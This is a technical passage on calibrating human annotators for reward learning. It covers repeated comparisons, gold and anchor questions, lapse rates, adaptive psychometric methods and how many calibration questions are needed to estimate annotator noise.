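Repeats can also test whether any reward function could represent an annotator's preferences. A reward function ranks the options, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A single observed cycle might be a slip, and repeats help show whether it is. In a study by Birnbaum, reported in *Dominance and transitivity*, 220 people judged each choice between gambles four times. After allowing for random errors, he estimated about 3 percent violations of transitivity. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used 15 repetitions of each of 10 pairs, in each of three categories, to study people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. These people's choices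 varied between repetitions but fitted a probabilistic model with a consistent underlying ranking.

Repeated comparisons cannot detect an error that the annotator makes every time. Someone who always prefers the longer answer, whatever its quality, will agree with themselves 100 percent of the time. This agreement measures how predictable they are, which is useful for the test of fit, but not how well their answers track a reward that the whole panel shares. A β based on repeats alone is therefore too high for a learner trying to find that reward.

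### Position, spacing and memory

The repeat should swap the left and right options. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand option agrees with themselves on every repeat if the order stays the same, and on none if it is swapped. Since noise alone never brings expected agreement below 50 percent, a rate clearly under that on swapped repeats indicates position bias.

Milder bias barely shows up in agreement. If putting an option on the left raises its chance of being chosen by d, agreement is only d² higher when the order is repeated than when it is swapped, so a 20-point bias makes a difference of 4 points. The share of left-hand choices is a better test, because the same bias moves it from 50 to 60 percent, provided that each option is equally likely to appear on either side. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* estimates noise and bias together from the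 agreement rate and the share of choices that went to the first of two sounds. In a study of people choosing between two chatbot responses, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant bias towards the first or the second (p = 0.593). That test covered the whole group, so annotators with opposite biases could cancel out, and it is worth running the test for each person.

Memory is the harder problem. If an annotator recognises 30 percent of the repeats and gives the old answer to those, agreement at a scaled gap of 1 rises from 61 to 72 percent. The formula then returns a scaled gap of 1.6, so β looks 60 percent higher than it is. An annotator who notices a repeat and wants to seem consistent may also look for the old answer instead of judging again, which has the same effect. The interface should hide earlier choices and not mark the pair as a repeat, and the instructions should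 not suggest that anyone is checking for consistency. Mixing repeats with new comparisons and swapping the sides on which the two options appear also make repeats harder to spot.

How long to wait before repeating a comparison depends on how memorable the options are. In the pattern-detection study, the second half of each 100-trial block repeated the first half in shuffled order. This was reasonable because nobody could memorise the patches of visual noise, but annotators may remember a distinctive chatbot answer for days. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) warn in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* that a long gap reduces memory effects but leaves more time for attitudes or circumstances to change.

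The analyst can check whether annotators are remembering their earlier answers by repeating comparisons after several delays, such as an hour, a day and a week, with similar pairs at each. If agreement is high after an hour, then drops and levels off, the early excess is probably memory and the later level is the better estimate of the annotator's consistency. Pairs that look like ties to the reward model also help. High agreement on them might reflect a preference that the model hasn't learned, but a real preference should still be there after a week. Faster answers on the repeats are weaker evidence of memory, because people speed up anyway. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelling social influence techniques in text became steadily faster throughout the main task, not only on the repeated items.

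That study also shows why disagreement between sessions isn't all noise. The annotators' labels before and after the main task agreed only moderately, with a mean Krippendorff's α of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Experts scored 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. But the researchers point out that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. A simple check is to count the changes in each direction. If the changes are only noise, an annotator should switch from the longer answer to the shorter one about as often as the reverse. The same applies to any other feature. If 18 of 20 switches go towards the shorter answer, the annotator's preferences have changed.

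Liebe and colleagues ran a fuller version of this check. They fitted a separate choice model to each of two surveys taken eleven months apart and let the amount of noise differ between them. The fitted preferences still differed, so noise could not account for the whole change. But when they converted the preferences into willingness to pay, it changed significantly for only one attribute.

### How often people repeat their choices

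*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preferences between language-model outputs. It studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal history. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same response pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first rated the response "much better" and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had rated it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors, and all the data come from ten people. The scale also allowed "about the same", and a tie in the second session counted as a failure to repeat, so these rates are somewhat lower than a forced choice would give.

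Researchers who survey consumer and health preferences have longer experience with repeated questions. In their discrete-choice tasks, people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as cost and waiting time. Liebe and colleagues review three health economics studies, led by Bryan, Ryan and Skjoldborg, that had two options per question, and report their own study, which had three options. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues asked online panels in Germany and France 16 repeated questions about cancer patients' quality of life.

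| Study | People and task | Delay | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 chatbot users, 75 response pairs | 3 days | 68% |
| Bryan | UK students, treatment of knee injuries | None, then 2 weeks | 86% both times |
| Ryan | 47 older people, 375 choices about social care | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Skjoldborg | Arthritis patients, medication | 4 months | 76%, then 87% |
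| Gamper and colleagues | 300 Germans, health states | 4 to 6 weeks | 80% |
| Gamper and colleagues | 305 French people, health states | 4 to 6 weeks | 71% |
| Liebe and colleagues | Wind-farm plans, three options | 11 months | 59% |

With three options, random choice would produce 33 percent agreement instead of 50, so the last row is not as bad as it looks. In Bryan's study, memory should have inflated agreement most on the immediate repeat, yet agreement was just as high two weeks later, so either memory mattered little or it lasted. The other differences are hard to interpret because the studies varied in population, subject and difficulty all at once. A designer can't assume that any of these rates will hold for the annotators in a new project.

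Ratings that look more stable often come from a more lenient measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were, then rated some pairs again in reversed order after a substantial delay. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale, but two ratings picked at random would be that close 52 percent of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores. The researchers counted an inconsistency whenever the same annotator scored two similar prompt-response pairs at least 15 points apart. They found that this was routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few unreliable ones. Because the pairs were not identical, some of the differences may have been justified.

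*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model on "much better" pairs only, and the model predicted 72.8 percent of choices. On such pairs people repeated their own choice 74 percent of the time, so a perfect model would score between 74 and 85 percent. The trained model may therefore be almost at the limit set by human noise or as much as 12 points below it. A language model acting as judge got 59.6 percent, which noise alone does not explain. Ties on the second day lowered the repeat rate, so the true range is probably a little higher and the judge's shortfall a little larger.

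### A repeat or a new comparison

If the goal is only to learn the reward, repeating a comparison usually gives less information than asking a new one. In comparison A from earlier, the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With β = 2, the first answer gives 0.47 bits and a repeat adds 0.21, whereas a new comparison of the same kind, about an unrelated gap, would add another 0.47. With β = 1, the first answer gives 0.16 bits and the repeat adds 0.13. The repeat therefore gives less than half as much information as the first answer for the steadier annotator (β = 2), but about four-fifths as much for the noisier one (β = 1).

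Research on labelling data finds a similar pattern. *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a paper on whether to spend a fixed budget correcting old labels or collecting new ones, cites a result by Khetan and Oh that labelling each example once beats labelling it several times when annotators are good enough. The advantage of new comparisons shrinks when options are scarce or hard to produce, as when a robot must physically perform each one. It remains when a language model can write another response in seconds, because an annotator who has forgotten a pair must reread all of it anyway.

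Repeats are also a crude way to decide which annotators to dismiss. An annotator with 89 percent accuracy fails a single repeat 20 percent of the time, and someone clicking at random passes half the time. Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015), in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, repeated five images and rejected anyone whose two scores, on a scale of 1 to 100, differed by more than 20 points on at least three of them. A worker who moved the slider to random positions would still pass about one time in four, and one who left it in the middle would always pass. Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022), in *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, repeated five videos of widely varying quality and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, which catches workers who rate everything the same. Both papers also report high "intra-subject" consistency,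 0.87 and 0.845, but these figures are correlations with the known scores of gold images and videos, not correlations between two showings of the same item.

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tested such screening in four choice surveys in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*. Repeated questions, and questions with an obviously better option, did not reliably identify bad respondents and reduced statistical power. In all but one scenario they did considerably worse than a test based on how well the fitted choice model predicts each person's ordinary answers, which needs no extra questions. In reward learning, however, a model fitted to the group also gives a poor score to someone with unusual but stable preferences, whereas repeated questions can distinguish that person from a careless one.

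Repeats are therefore easiest to justify when β is unknown or the reward model may be wrong. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to β = 0.5 and β = 2. One answer to comparison A provides no information about β. Asking A again provides 0.055 bits about β, as well as some information about the reward. A single gold question with the same gap would provide 0.067 bits about β but none about the reward, and someone would first have to establish which option is better.

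## Choosing comparisons with a known answer

When a comparison has a known answer, the analyst can mark each response right or wrong, which isn't possible with repeated comparisons alone. The meaning of the error rate depends on the size of the reward gap between the two options and on whether the analyst knows that size.

Suppose an annotator gets 8 percent of a set of equally hard gold questions wrong. If the analyst knows only which option is better in each pair, they can estimate only the scaled gap (β times the reward gap), which is about 2.4. If they also know that each reward gap is 2.4 units, the questions are anchors, and β is about 1. If the gaps are so wide that an attentive person would almost never err, the mistakes come from lapses, and the lapse rate is about 16 percent, twice the error rate.

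| Question | What the analyst knows | What the errors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gold question | The better option | The scaled gap and the sign of β, or the ratios between annotators' β values if they all answer it |
| Anchor comparison | The better option and the gap | β itself, after allowing for lapses |
| Easy calibration question | The better option, and that the gap is very wide | λ, which is twice the error rate |

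### The best difficulty for measuring β

For an annotator who never lapses, one answer to an anchor provides Δ²p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about β. Widening the gap increases Δ², which reflects how far a given change in β moves the scaled gap, but it reduces p(1 − p) because the answer becomes more predictable.

To find the best compromise, replace Δ with x/β, where x is the scaled gap. The information becomes x²p(1 − p)/β². As x grows, the logarithm of x² rises at a rate of 2/x, while the logarithm of p(1 − p) falls at a rate of 2p − 1. The information peaks where the two rates are equal:

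x(2p − 1) = 2.

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where the annotator is right about 92 percent of the time and each answer provides 0.44/β² units of information. The table gives the information at other difficulties as a share of this maximum. Its last column covers the reverse problem, where the learner knows β and wants to measure the gap.

| Scaled gap | Accuracy | Information about β | Information about the gap |
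|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 42% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 18% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 48% | 4% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% | 1% |

An anchor that the annotator gets right between 80 and 97 percent of the time provides at least 70 percent of the maximum information about their noise level. At 99 percent accuracy, an anchor provides about half the maximum, even though it feels fair because nearly everyone passes it.

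A comparison gives the most information about the gap between two options when they are tied, where the choice curve is steepest, as long as the learner doesn't already know they are tied. Close pairs therefore make good target comparisons but poor anchors.

### A ladder of gaps

The best gap is 2.4/β, so choosing it requires knowing β, which is what the analyst is trying to measure. A gap of 2.4 is ideal for an annotator with β = 1. For one with β = 3, the scaled gap is 7.2, and each answer provides about an eleventh of the information that the best gap would. This annotator errs about once in 1,300 answers, so twenty such questions will almost certainly produce a perfect score, which fits β = 30 about as well as β = 3.

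Questions that are too hard lose less information about β than questions that are too easy. For an annotator with β = 1/3, a gap of 2.4 has a scaled gap of 0.8 and still provides 31 percent of the maximum information. An analyst who can use only one difficulty and has no idea of β should therefore err on the side of harder questions.

Using anchors with a range of gaps is safer than giving them all the same gap. The next table compares a set of anchors that all have a gap of 2.4 with a set split equally among gaps of 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8. Each figure is the average information per question, as a share of the most that any question could provide about that annotator.

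| Annotator's β | All gaps 2.4 | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 55% |
| 2 | 42% | 51% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% |
| 4 | 1% | 36% |

For an annotator whose ideal gap is 2.4, the ladder provides just over half of the maximum information. It provides more than a third of the maximum for every β in the table from 0.5 to 4, an eightfold range that is wider than the sixfold variation Xing found in perceptual judgements. Each gap in the ladder is double the previous one, which suits β because it varies between people by multiples.

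Designers who have gold questions but don't know the gaps can build a rough ladder from pilot data. An annotator with β = 1 would get the four rungs right 65, 77, 92 and 99 percent of the time, so the designer can look for gold questions that a pilot panel answers correctly at about those rates. The designer then has to fit the gaps along with every annotator's β, using one of the reference conventions to set the scale.

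A ladder also helps check the choice model. Without lapses, doubling the gap should double the log-odds of a correct answer. If the log-odds level off at the widest gaps, the annotator is probably lapsing. If most annotators do worse than expected on one rung, the stated gap for that rung is probably wrong.

### Very easy questions and the lapse rate

Very easy questions are the best way to measure λ. If β is known and the lapse rate is 10 percent, a very easy question provides about 3.3 times as much information about λ as a question at a scaled gap of 2.4, and more than 80 times as much as one at 0.5. But an annotator with that lapse rate gets only about one in twenty easy questions wrong, so measuring λ well takes many of them.

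Leaving lapses out of the model biases the estimate of β downwards, and the bias is largest for the questions that look most reliable. The table shows what an analyst who assumes λ = 0 would conclude about an annotator whose lapse rate is 10 percent.

| True scaled gap | Accuracy | Apparent scaled gap | Apparent β as a share of true β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.9 | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 1.7 | 84% |
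| 4 | 93% | 2.6 | 66% |
| 6 | 95% | 2.9 | 48% |
| 8 | 95% | 2.9 | 37% |

A true scaled gap of 6 looks like 2.9, so β appears to be half its real value. An annotator with twice the β would have a scaled gap of 12 on the same questions, and it too would look like 2.9. The analyst would conclude that the two people are equally consistent, because the test has measured their lapses and labelled the result β. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* illustrates the problem with a simulated observer who lapses 20 percent of the time: fitting a curve with no lapse rate gives a biased slope. (A psychometric function is a curve that relates a person's accuracy to the strength of a signal, and its slope corresponds to β.)

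Adding λ to the fit is not enough if the data contain no easy questions. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns that researchers often let the lapse rate vary without collecting answers near the top of the curve, where accuracy has almost stopped rising. Fixing λ at a guessed value is also risky. Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that when a procedure chooses difficulties adaptively and assumes the wrong lapse rate, the estimated slope can be substantially biased.

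Even when λ is known, lapses make β harder to measure. At a lapse rate of 10 percent, the best scaled gap falls from 2.4 to about 2.0, and the most information one answer can provide about β falls by nearly 40 percent.

*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors on the easiest items can also come from low sensitivity or from a range of difficulties that is too narrow, and counts as lapses only the errors that persist at the top of the psychometric curve. A question that is trivial for an annotator with β = 2 may not be trivial for one with β = 0.5. At a gap of 6, an annotator with β = 0.5 errs 4.7 percent of the time without ever lapsing, which looks like a lapse rate of 9 percent. Adding a second set of easy questions with twice the gap would distinguish low consistency from lapses. At a gap of 12, errors from low consistency should drop to about 0.2 percent,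 while errors from lapses should stay at about 5 percent.

### Choosing the next difficulty from earlier answers

A fixed ladder gives each annotator some questions at difficulty levels that suit other people better. Perception researchers have the same problem when they measure the faintest sound or pattern a person can detect. They call the fixed ladder the method of constant stimuli, and they have also developed several procedures that choose the next difficulty from the answers so far.

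Shen, Dai and Richards (2014), in *A MATLAB toolbox for the efficient estimation of the psychometric function*, describe a procedure that asks questions only at the "sweet points", the difficulties that best reveal each parameter. The slope has two, one near the bottom of the curve and one near the top. In reward comparisons, both have a scaled gap of 2.4, one with the better option on the left and the other with it on the right, which is one more reason to balance the sides. The sweet point for lapses is the strongest available signal. (Their lapse rate is the error rate at the top of the curve, which is λ/2 in the notation used here.) They report that three adaptive procedures gave good estimates when the expected lapse rate was low, but this one did better when it was high.

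The simplest adaptive rule is a staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any mistake. Shen and colleagues explain that this rule settles at the difficulty where a person is right 71 percent of the time. Comparisons at that difficulty give only 37 percent of the maximum information about β. To settle at 92 percent, the staircase would need eight correct answers in a row before making the task harder, so the difficulty would barely change in a short session.

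The more flexible psi method, due to Kontsevich and Tyler, keeps a probability for every combination of threshold and slope on a grid. The threshold is the signal strength at which a person reaches a set level of accuracy. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* explains that after each answer, the method updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the difficulty expected to leave the least uncertainty after one more answer. This is the same principle as choosing target comparisons by expected information gain, applied to the annotator instead of the reward. The paper's simulations set the lapse rate to zero, an assumption that distorts β when people do lapse.

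Prins proposed the psi-marginal method to deal with this. A method that ignores λ asks too few easy questions, and the remaining uncertainty about λ makes the slope uncertain too. Prins found that a method that tries to measure λ precisely wastes many trials on a parameter that is not itself of interest. The psi-marginal method keeps track of λ but aims only to reduce uncertainty about the parameters of interest, so it asks very easy questions only when they are the best way to do that. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes software in which the user marks each parameter as a target, a nuisance or fixed. When the aim is to measure an annotator, β should be the target and λ a nuisance, with the threshold fixed at a gap of zero unless the annotator may favour one side. The software runs the original psi method by default, so these settings need attention.

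Adaptive methods need fewer answers than a fixed ladder, at least in simulations. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated people choosing which of two stimuli contained a signal. With 120 trials, the psi-marginal method was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as psi. But they were estimating the threshold, which is already known in reward learning, and treated slope as a nuisance parameter, so the advantage for measuring β may be larger or smaller. They also simulated people who answered at random. When the methods assumed the usual rising curve, all of them, including constant stimuli, misclassified such a person as capable in at most about 1 percent of runs.

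These methods assume that the experimenter can set the difficulty of each question, as with the brightness of a light. Using an adaptive method with annotators therefore requires a large stock of anchors whose gaps have already been measured. With ordinary gold questions, whose gaps are unknown, it is better to give every annotator the same fixed ladder, because the shared questions put their β values on the same scale.

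### Ways of building gold questions

The four main ways of making gold questions differ in cost and in how much they reveal about the gap.

| Method | Cost | What the designer knows about the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Several expert answers per question | Little, except that it is seldom small | Agreement favours easy pairs |
| Deliberately degraded option | Low, since software can do it | Its direction, and usually that more damage widens it | Tests for one kind of flaw |
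| Option worse on every attribute | Low, if the options have measurable attributes | Its direction | Everyone must agree on which way each attribute counts |
| Instructed reward | Time to explain the reward to annotators | Its direction and size | Measures rule-following |

#### Expert consensus

Expert-labeled pairs are the most natural gold questions because they can come straight from the real work. The usual approach is to keep only the pairs on which all the experts agree. Suppose three experts answer independently. On pairs that each gets right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 73 percent, and the agreed answer is wrong only about once in 700 cases. On pairs that each gets right 60 percent of the time, they agree on only 28 percent, and 23 percent of the agreed answers are wrong. Filtering by consensus therefore removes most of the hard pairs needed for the lower rungs of the ladder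 and leaves many errors among the rest. Each hard question that passes the filter also takes about 11 expert answers, compared with four for an easier one.

Wrong answers in the gold set affect measured accuracy in the same way as lapses. If a share w of the gold answers is wrong, regardless of the gap, an annotator appears to be correct with probability w + (1 − 2w)σ(βΔ), which is the lapse formula with λ = 2w. A gold set with 5 percent of its answers wrong will therefore make a panel that never lapses appear to lapse 10 percent of the time. But lapses fall on different questions for different annotators, whereas a wrong gold answer makes nearly everyone fail the same question. Before blaming annotators, the analyst should recheck any easy gold question that most otherwise accurate annotators get wrong.

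*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that can reduce the expert hours needed. Hung and colleagues use a probabilistic model to find the crowd answers that are most useful for an expert to check. Oleson and colleagues generate gold questions with a program, which produced more gold without raising the cost.

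#### Deliberately degraded options

Damaging a good option gives a pair whose better option is known in advance. Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *QAScore* to screen crowdworkers who rated computer-generated questions about a passage. To degrade a question, a program replaced a short stretch of it with the same number of words from another passage, replacing more words in longer questions (four in a question of 9 to 15 words, for instance). Each 20-item task contained 11 ordinary questions, degraded versions of six of them, and three exact repeats. A worker passed if a statistical test found that they rated the originals significantly higher than the degraded versions.

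Only 123 of 356 workers passed the screening in the first run and 105 of 283 in the second. The rankings of the question-writing systems were very similar in the two runs, with a correlation of 0.955 between the overall scores. Both sets of scores came from workers who had passed, so the correlation doesn't show how much the screening contributed.

The low pass rate also doesn't mean that two-thirds of the workers were careless, because significance depends on how much data there is as well as on how well a worker discriminates. Workers who failed had completed fewer tasks on average (in the first run, 1.9 compared with 2.7). An estimate of β or λ with its margin of error would have separated workers who were clearly poor from those who had done too little to be judged. Ji and colleagues collected ratings, whereas a reward learner would show the original and the damaged version side by side,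 which makes the damage easier to spot.

Degradation is also a convenient way to build a ladder of questions, because the designer can control how much an answer is degraded. Replacing one word might give a hard question and replacing ten an easy one. The analyst still has to estimate the size of each gap from a panel's answers. But an annotator who always notices garbled words may miss a confident factual error in a fluent answer, so β for the garbled pairs could overstate the annotator's consistency on real ones.

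#### Options worse on every attribute

A designer who can list the attributes that matter can choose comparisons with a known answer without an expert. For example, if one robot path to a cup is slower, jerkier and closer to the user's face than another, the other path is better however the user weighs speed, smoothness and distance, as long as the user prefers more of each. This assumption can fail, since someone who finds fast robots alarming may prefer the slower path. The method suits options with a few measurable attributes and is hard to apply to essays or chatbot answers.

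Designers usually make the worse option much worse, so the question mainly measures lapses. An annotator with β = 0.5 still answers correctly 98 percent of the time when the gap is 8. This may help explain why Jonker and colleagues found that questions with an obviously better option did not reliably identify bad respondents. But a path that is only slightly worse in every respect gives a small gap whose direction is still certain, so this method can also produce the hard gold questions that expert consensus tends to filter out.

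#### Instructed rewards

A designer can also tell annotators which reward to use, such as 2 points for every object put away and −1 for every metre travelled, and ask them to choose the option with the higher score. Ghosal and colleagues did this with their own reward. The reward determines which option is better and by how much, so every question has a known answer and the designer can choose the size of the gap.

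Comparisons based on an instructed reward measure how reliably someone applies another person's rule. An annotator who does the sum on paper will be almost perfect, while one who forgets the penalty will make the same mistake every time, and neither result is much evidence of how consistently they follow their own preferences. The unit of β is a point on the instructed scale, which may not match the scale of the reward the system is meant to learn. Instructed rewards are therefore more useful for comparing annotators, or one person's consistency across interfaces, than for estimating a β to use directly in the main task.

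### How gold questions go wrong

Annotators sometimes recognise gold questions. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that workers notice and flag these questions when they keep seeing the same small pool. If annotators take extra care over gold questions, or already know the answers, the estimate of their β will be too high. Suppose an annotator has a scaled gap of 1 and would normally be right 73 percent of the time, but recognises half the gold questions and always gets those right. Accuracy rises to 87 percent, which corresponds to a scaled gap of 1.9, so the estimated β is almost twice the true value.

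If annotators recognize gold questions, their accuracy should be higher on those that have been in circulation for weeks than on new ones of the same difficulty, and they may answer the old ones unusually quickly. It is also suspicious when an annotator does very well on gold questions but disagrees with themselves on repeats of ordinary pairs with similar gaps. Recognition is less likely if the pool is larger, questions are retired regularly, and gold questions look like the rest of the work, since a garbled sentence in an otherwise fluent set is easy to spot as a test.

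A mismatch between the gold questions and the real work is harder to notice, because the annotators may be behaving honestly. A β measured on short factual questions may be far too high for long answers about personal problems. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend that gold questions be representative of the dataset and cover edge cases and ambiguous tasks. But in their own experiment they left out images with ambiguous faces, such as statues and cartoon characters, so that they could score the answers definitively. Anyone who designs gold questions has the same reason to prefer clear cases. The gold should at least cover the main types of prompt in proportion to their share of the real work, so that the analyst can check whether accuracy varies between them.

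The better answer should also be the longer one in about half of the gold questions, and should appear on the left in about half. If the better answer is the longer one in 80 percent of them, an annotator who always picks the longer answer scores 80 percent without reading anything, which looks like a scaled gap of 1.4.

The most serious failure occurs when the gold answers reflect the designer's values. A designer who prefers cautious medical advice may mark the more cautious answer as correct, even though some annotators reasonably prefer a more direct one. Suppose one of these annotators has a scaled gap of 3 on every question but disagrees with the designer about which option is better on one question in five. Their accuracy against the gold answers is 77 percent instead of 95, and the fitted β is about 40 percent of the true value. The learner then gives this person's answers less weight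 throughout the dataset, including on questions where they and the designer agree, and the learned reward moves towards the designer's preferences. The effect is easy to miss because giving less weight to inaccurate annotators is a normal part of quality control.

Repeating some of the gold questions can show when an annotator's mistakes don't come from noise. A person who is right 77 percent of the time because of noise should repeat their answer on about 65 percent of those questions, while the annotator in the example would do so on 91 percent. That annotator's mistakes would also cluster on one kind of question, such as medical advice. If this pattern appears, the analyst should remove those questions from the gold set and treat them as target comparisons.

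### Showing annotators the right answer

Gold questions are normally hidden among the others, but a designer can also reveal the correct answer after each one, which is called visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, by having workers draw boxes around every face in a photograph. Each of the 140 images contained one to 14 faces. After a visible gold question, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, the number of faces they had missed and a score for each box. The researchers scored quality from 0 to 100 by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones.

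They compared visible gold with an ordinary version of the task and several other ways of improving quality. Visible gold was the only initial method that helped.

| Version of the task | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7 |
| Workers building on one another's boxes | 55.6 |
| Bonus paid afterwards for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Pay proportional to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Splitting images into small tasks, workers marking the faces first | 71.7 |
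| Visible gold, one for every four ordinary tasks | 75.5 |
| Visible gold, improved version | 79.3 |

The improved version gave workers gold questions often at first and less often later, added an extra one after each failure, and blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. It also showed workers their running score and offered them bonuses. It raised the overlap by 5.6 points over the ordinary task and by 3.8 over the basic visible gold. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered, although changing only the timing of the gold questions made little difference (75.5 to 75.7). Threatening workers with exclusion worked about as well as offering them a bonus.

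Some of the gain may have come from a change in who did the work. Many workers in the visible-gold conditions left after a few tasks, which the researchers welcomed as a sign that quality checks were driving some people away. Such departures can raise the average even if no one learns to draw better boxes.

The timing of the questions matters more for measuring annotators than for raising average quality. Work got worse over time in the ordinary task and when all the gold questions came at the start, but quality held steady when they appeared throughout. An analyst who measures β only in an opening test may therefore overestimate it for the rest of the session, and should spread calibration questions over the whole job.

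It is unclear how far the benefit extends to preference comparisons. The edge of a face is a matter of fact, so feedback moves workers closer to the truth. Telling annotators that they should have preferred the other answer teaches them the designer's preferences, and their later answers may match the gold answers without revealing much about their own views. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, warn that the examples chosen for feedback can bias answers even in ordinary labelling tasks. Feedback also makes gold questions easier to recognise, because workers who have seen them can tell others and third-party plug-ins can flag them in advance.

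For reward learning, it is safer to use visible gold only in a training phase and only for matters of fact, such as whether an answer contains an arithmetic mistake or ignores the instructions. The questions that measure β and λ should stay hidden and should not appear in training. An analyst who gives feedback during the main task should fit β separately for the answers before and after it, since the feedback is meant to change how the annotator answers.

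## How many calibration questions to ask

Fewer than ten calibration questions are usually enough to detect an annotator who is clicking at random, but measuring an annotator's β to within 10 percent takes more than 200. Each calibration question replaces a target comparison, so the right number depends on what the estimate is for.

### Measuring β to a chosen precision

At the best difficulty, a scaled gap of 2.4, one answer to an anchor provides 0.44/β² units of Fisher information about β. Information adds up over independent answers, and the standard error is the inverse square root of the total, so after n answers

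standard error of β ÷ β ≈ 1/√(0.44n) ≈ 1.51/√n.

β has cancelled out. A careful annotator and a careless one therefore need the same number of questions, as long as each gets questions at their own best difficulty. The table gives the number of anchors for an annotator who never lapses. Its last column uses the ladder of gaps from the previous section (0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8) for an annotator with β = 1.

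| Relative standard error of β | Scaled gap 0.5 | Scaled gap 1 | Scaled gap 2.4 | Scaled gap 4.6 | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 21 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| 30% | 190 | 57 | 26 | 54 | 47 |
| 20% | 426 | 128 | 57 | 120 | 104 |
| 10% | 1,703 | 509 | 228 | 480 | 415 |

Using questions that the annotator gets right 73 percent of the time (a scaled gap of 1) or 99 percent of the time (4.6) roughly doubles the number of questions needed. Using close comparisons, with a scaled gap of 0.5, multiplies it by more than seven. A known lapse rate of 10 percent also raises the number, from 57 to 93.

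Comparing two annotators takes more questions than measuring one, because both estimates are noisy. Showing that one annotator's β is twice another's, by a margin of two standard errors, takes about 38 questions per annotator, asked at the difficulty most informative for that person. Showing a 20 percent difference takes about 550 each. Few projects can ask that many questions, so a small difference in fitted β between annotators is seldom strong evidence of a real difference.

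### Perfect scores and infinite estimates

The standard error formula is a large-sample approximation. With ten questions, it gives a relative standard error of 48 percent, but the estimates are not spread evenly around the true value. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 answers ten anchors, each with a gap of 2.4. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is the log-odds of the fraction of correct answers, divided by the gap.

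| Correct answers out of 10 | Chance | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | Infinite |
| 9 | 38% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.58 |
| 7 or fewer | 4% | 0.35 or less |

The most likely result is a perfect score, which gives an infinite estimate of β. Every other result gives an estimate below the true value. The questions are at the ideal difficulty, but the sample is too small to reliably include a mistake. The chance of a perfect score is still 18 percent with 20 questions and 7 percent with 30, and it drops below 5 percent at 35.

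A perfect score gives a lower limit on β. With 95 percent confidence, β is at least 0.44 after 10 correct answers out of 10, and at least 1 after 35 out of 35.

Harder questions make perfect scores rarer but very low scores more common. At a scaled gap of 1, only 4 percent of annotators would get all ten right, but about 10 percent would get five or fewer, which makes the estimate zero or negative. The usual remedy, covered in the next section, is a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards those of the rest of the panel.

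### Measuring lapses

On very easy questions, an annotator with lapse rate λ errs with probability λ/2. If λ is 5 percent, that is one mistake in 40 answers, and the chance of seeing no mistake in n answers is 0.975ⁿ. It takes 119 questions to bring that chance below 5 percent. Measuring λ takes more questions than seeing a single error does, as the last column shows.

| Lapse rate | Easy questions for a 95% chance of at least one error | Easy questions for a relative standard error of 50% |
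|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 36 |
| 10% | 59 | 76 |
| 5% | 119 | 156 |
| 2% | 299 | 396 |

An annotator who answers 20 easy questions without a mistake could still have a lapse rate as high as 28 percent, by the usual 95 percent limit. Most projects therefore cannot measure λ for each person and have to estimate an average instead. If 50 annotators answer 12 easy questions each and the average lapse rate is 5 percent, the 600 answers determine that average to within about 1.3 percentage points. This is good enough to keep the panel's typical lapses from distorting the estimate of β, but it does not identify an annotator who lapses 30 percent of the time.

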